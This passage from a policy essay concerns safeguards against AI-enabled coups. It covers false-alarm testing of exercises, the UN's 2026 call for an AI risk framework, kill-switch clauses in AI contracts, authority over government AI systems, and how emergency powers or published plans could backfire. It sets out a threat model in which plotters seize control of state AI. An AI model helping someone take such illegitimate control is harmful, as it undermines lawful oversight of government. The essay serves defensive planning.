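Some of the sessions should contain no coup at all, so that organisers can see how often officials raise a false alarm. A handful of sessions would say little about this. If officials raise no false alarm in n innocent scenarios, the highest false-alarm rate that remains plausible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, is

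1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The true rate could still be as high as 63 per cent after three sessions, 26 per cent after 10 and 3 per cent after 100. RAND's record shows that 100 sessions are feasible.

### The UN's call for a framework within a year

On 23 November 2026 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, closed a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, by asking governments to begin discussing a multilateral "AI Risk Management Framework". He wanted it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that could not manage this alone, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he asked governments to finish it within a year and to be more open about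 serious incidents and near misses. The next day he told the Security Council that governments also needed common ways to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

At the General Assembly in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). But the United States rejects global rules for AI, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so most of the work will fall to his successor. Even after a pandemic that had killed millions, governments needed almost three and a half years to negotiate the WHO's Pandemic Agreement, which they adopted in May 2025 with an important part on sharing pathogens unfinished. A year looks optimistic for an AI framework unless it is very narrow or a serious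 AI incident makes it urgent.

Guterres said in Bridgetown that power was moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons", but the measures he listed are about whether models are safe. A model could pass every safety test and still follow a usurper's orders. To help against coups, the framework would also have to cover who may give orders to a government's AI systems. For instance, it could ask each country to publish which officials must approve a change to the list of people with that authority.

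The summit's host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, agreed that Barbados should have a "kill switch" to cut off a foreign company's models in an emergency, and wanted this to be a condition of buying them. A country could put such a clause in its next contract without waiting for a treaty. The switch would be useful if plotters captured the supplier or the supplier's government. In a coup in Barbados itself, the plotters might control the switch, so the contract would have to give someone else the right to use it too, such as the speaker of parliament or the highest court.

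President Emmanuel Macron of France told the summit that 18 heads of state and government had signed the Paris Call, and argued that companies should have to accept its principles before selling in a market. This requirement would put more pressure on companies if the signatories included the largest markets. It could also be used against a government that took power in a coup, since companies that kept serving that government would risk losing customers elsewhere.

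### How a plan could backfire

Emergency powers could help the kind of leader they are supposed to stop. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to have powers, such as demanding data quickly and restricting how AI systems operate, that start automatically once a trigger is met. A president could exaggerate an AI incident, or stage one, and use these powers to shut down the opposition's systems. The political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that democracies were 75 per cent more likely to erode during a state of emergency. This may be partly because countries in trouble are more likely to declare emergencies, but the pattern is still a reason for caution.

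Wilkinson and colleagues reply that courts and the public must be able to scrutinise any such powers. South Africa's constitution sets more specific limits. A state of emergency lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a simple majority, and each later one needs 60 per cent of the members.

South Korea had a similar safeguard when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to parliament. The constitution obliges the president to lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly demands it. Lawmakers climbed fences, and 190 of them voted unanimously to end it about two and a half hours after the declaration. Yoon complied before dawn. The soldiers had hesitated, and lawmakers had used their phones to call one another and the public to the building. If the president had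 put robots at the doors and controlled the phone network, he could have prevented the vote. A parliament that wants to keep this safeguard needs another place to meet and a way to vote that the executive cannot switch off.

To respond to a coup abroad, governments need few new powers over their own citizens, because they would mostly be withholding recognition, money, chips and AI services from the usurper. A government could still abuse a plan for such a response by calling a rival's legitimate election a coup. Requiring several countries to agree, consulting independent observers and letting the measures expire after two weeks would make this abuse harder.

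Publishing the plan would give up surprise, which helped the freeze of Russia's reserves work. If plotters knew that foreign cloud companies would cut them off when parliament stopped meeting, they would move the ministries' AI to their own data centres first. But consequences can deter officers from joining a coup only if the officers know about them. Governments could publish what would trigger the plan and their promise not to recognise a usurper, and keep secret which services they would suspend, how, and through whom they would contact the lawful side.

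A published plan could also start the scramble for power it was meant to prevent. If it named one data centre or company as the key to controlling the state, rival factions would know what to seize, and each might move first for fear that the other would. Spreading control over several operators and requiring more than one approval for important commands would make a seizure less rewarding, while giving foreign response teams a master switch would make it more so.

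Even an exercise can look like a conspiracy. In September 2020 Michael Anton, a former Trump administration official, cited the Transition Integrity Project's exercises as a sign that Democrats were preparing a coup. A foreign plan for a disputed American election would attract far more suspicion, and China's government would probably treat any plan that covered China as preparation for regime change. The countries that drafted the plan could reduce some of this suspicion by inviting all major parties to the exercises and publishing the results. They would also have to accept the same trigger themselves. If a French or British leader refused to leave office, the other members could then suspend that country without its government's consent.
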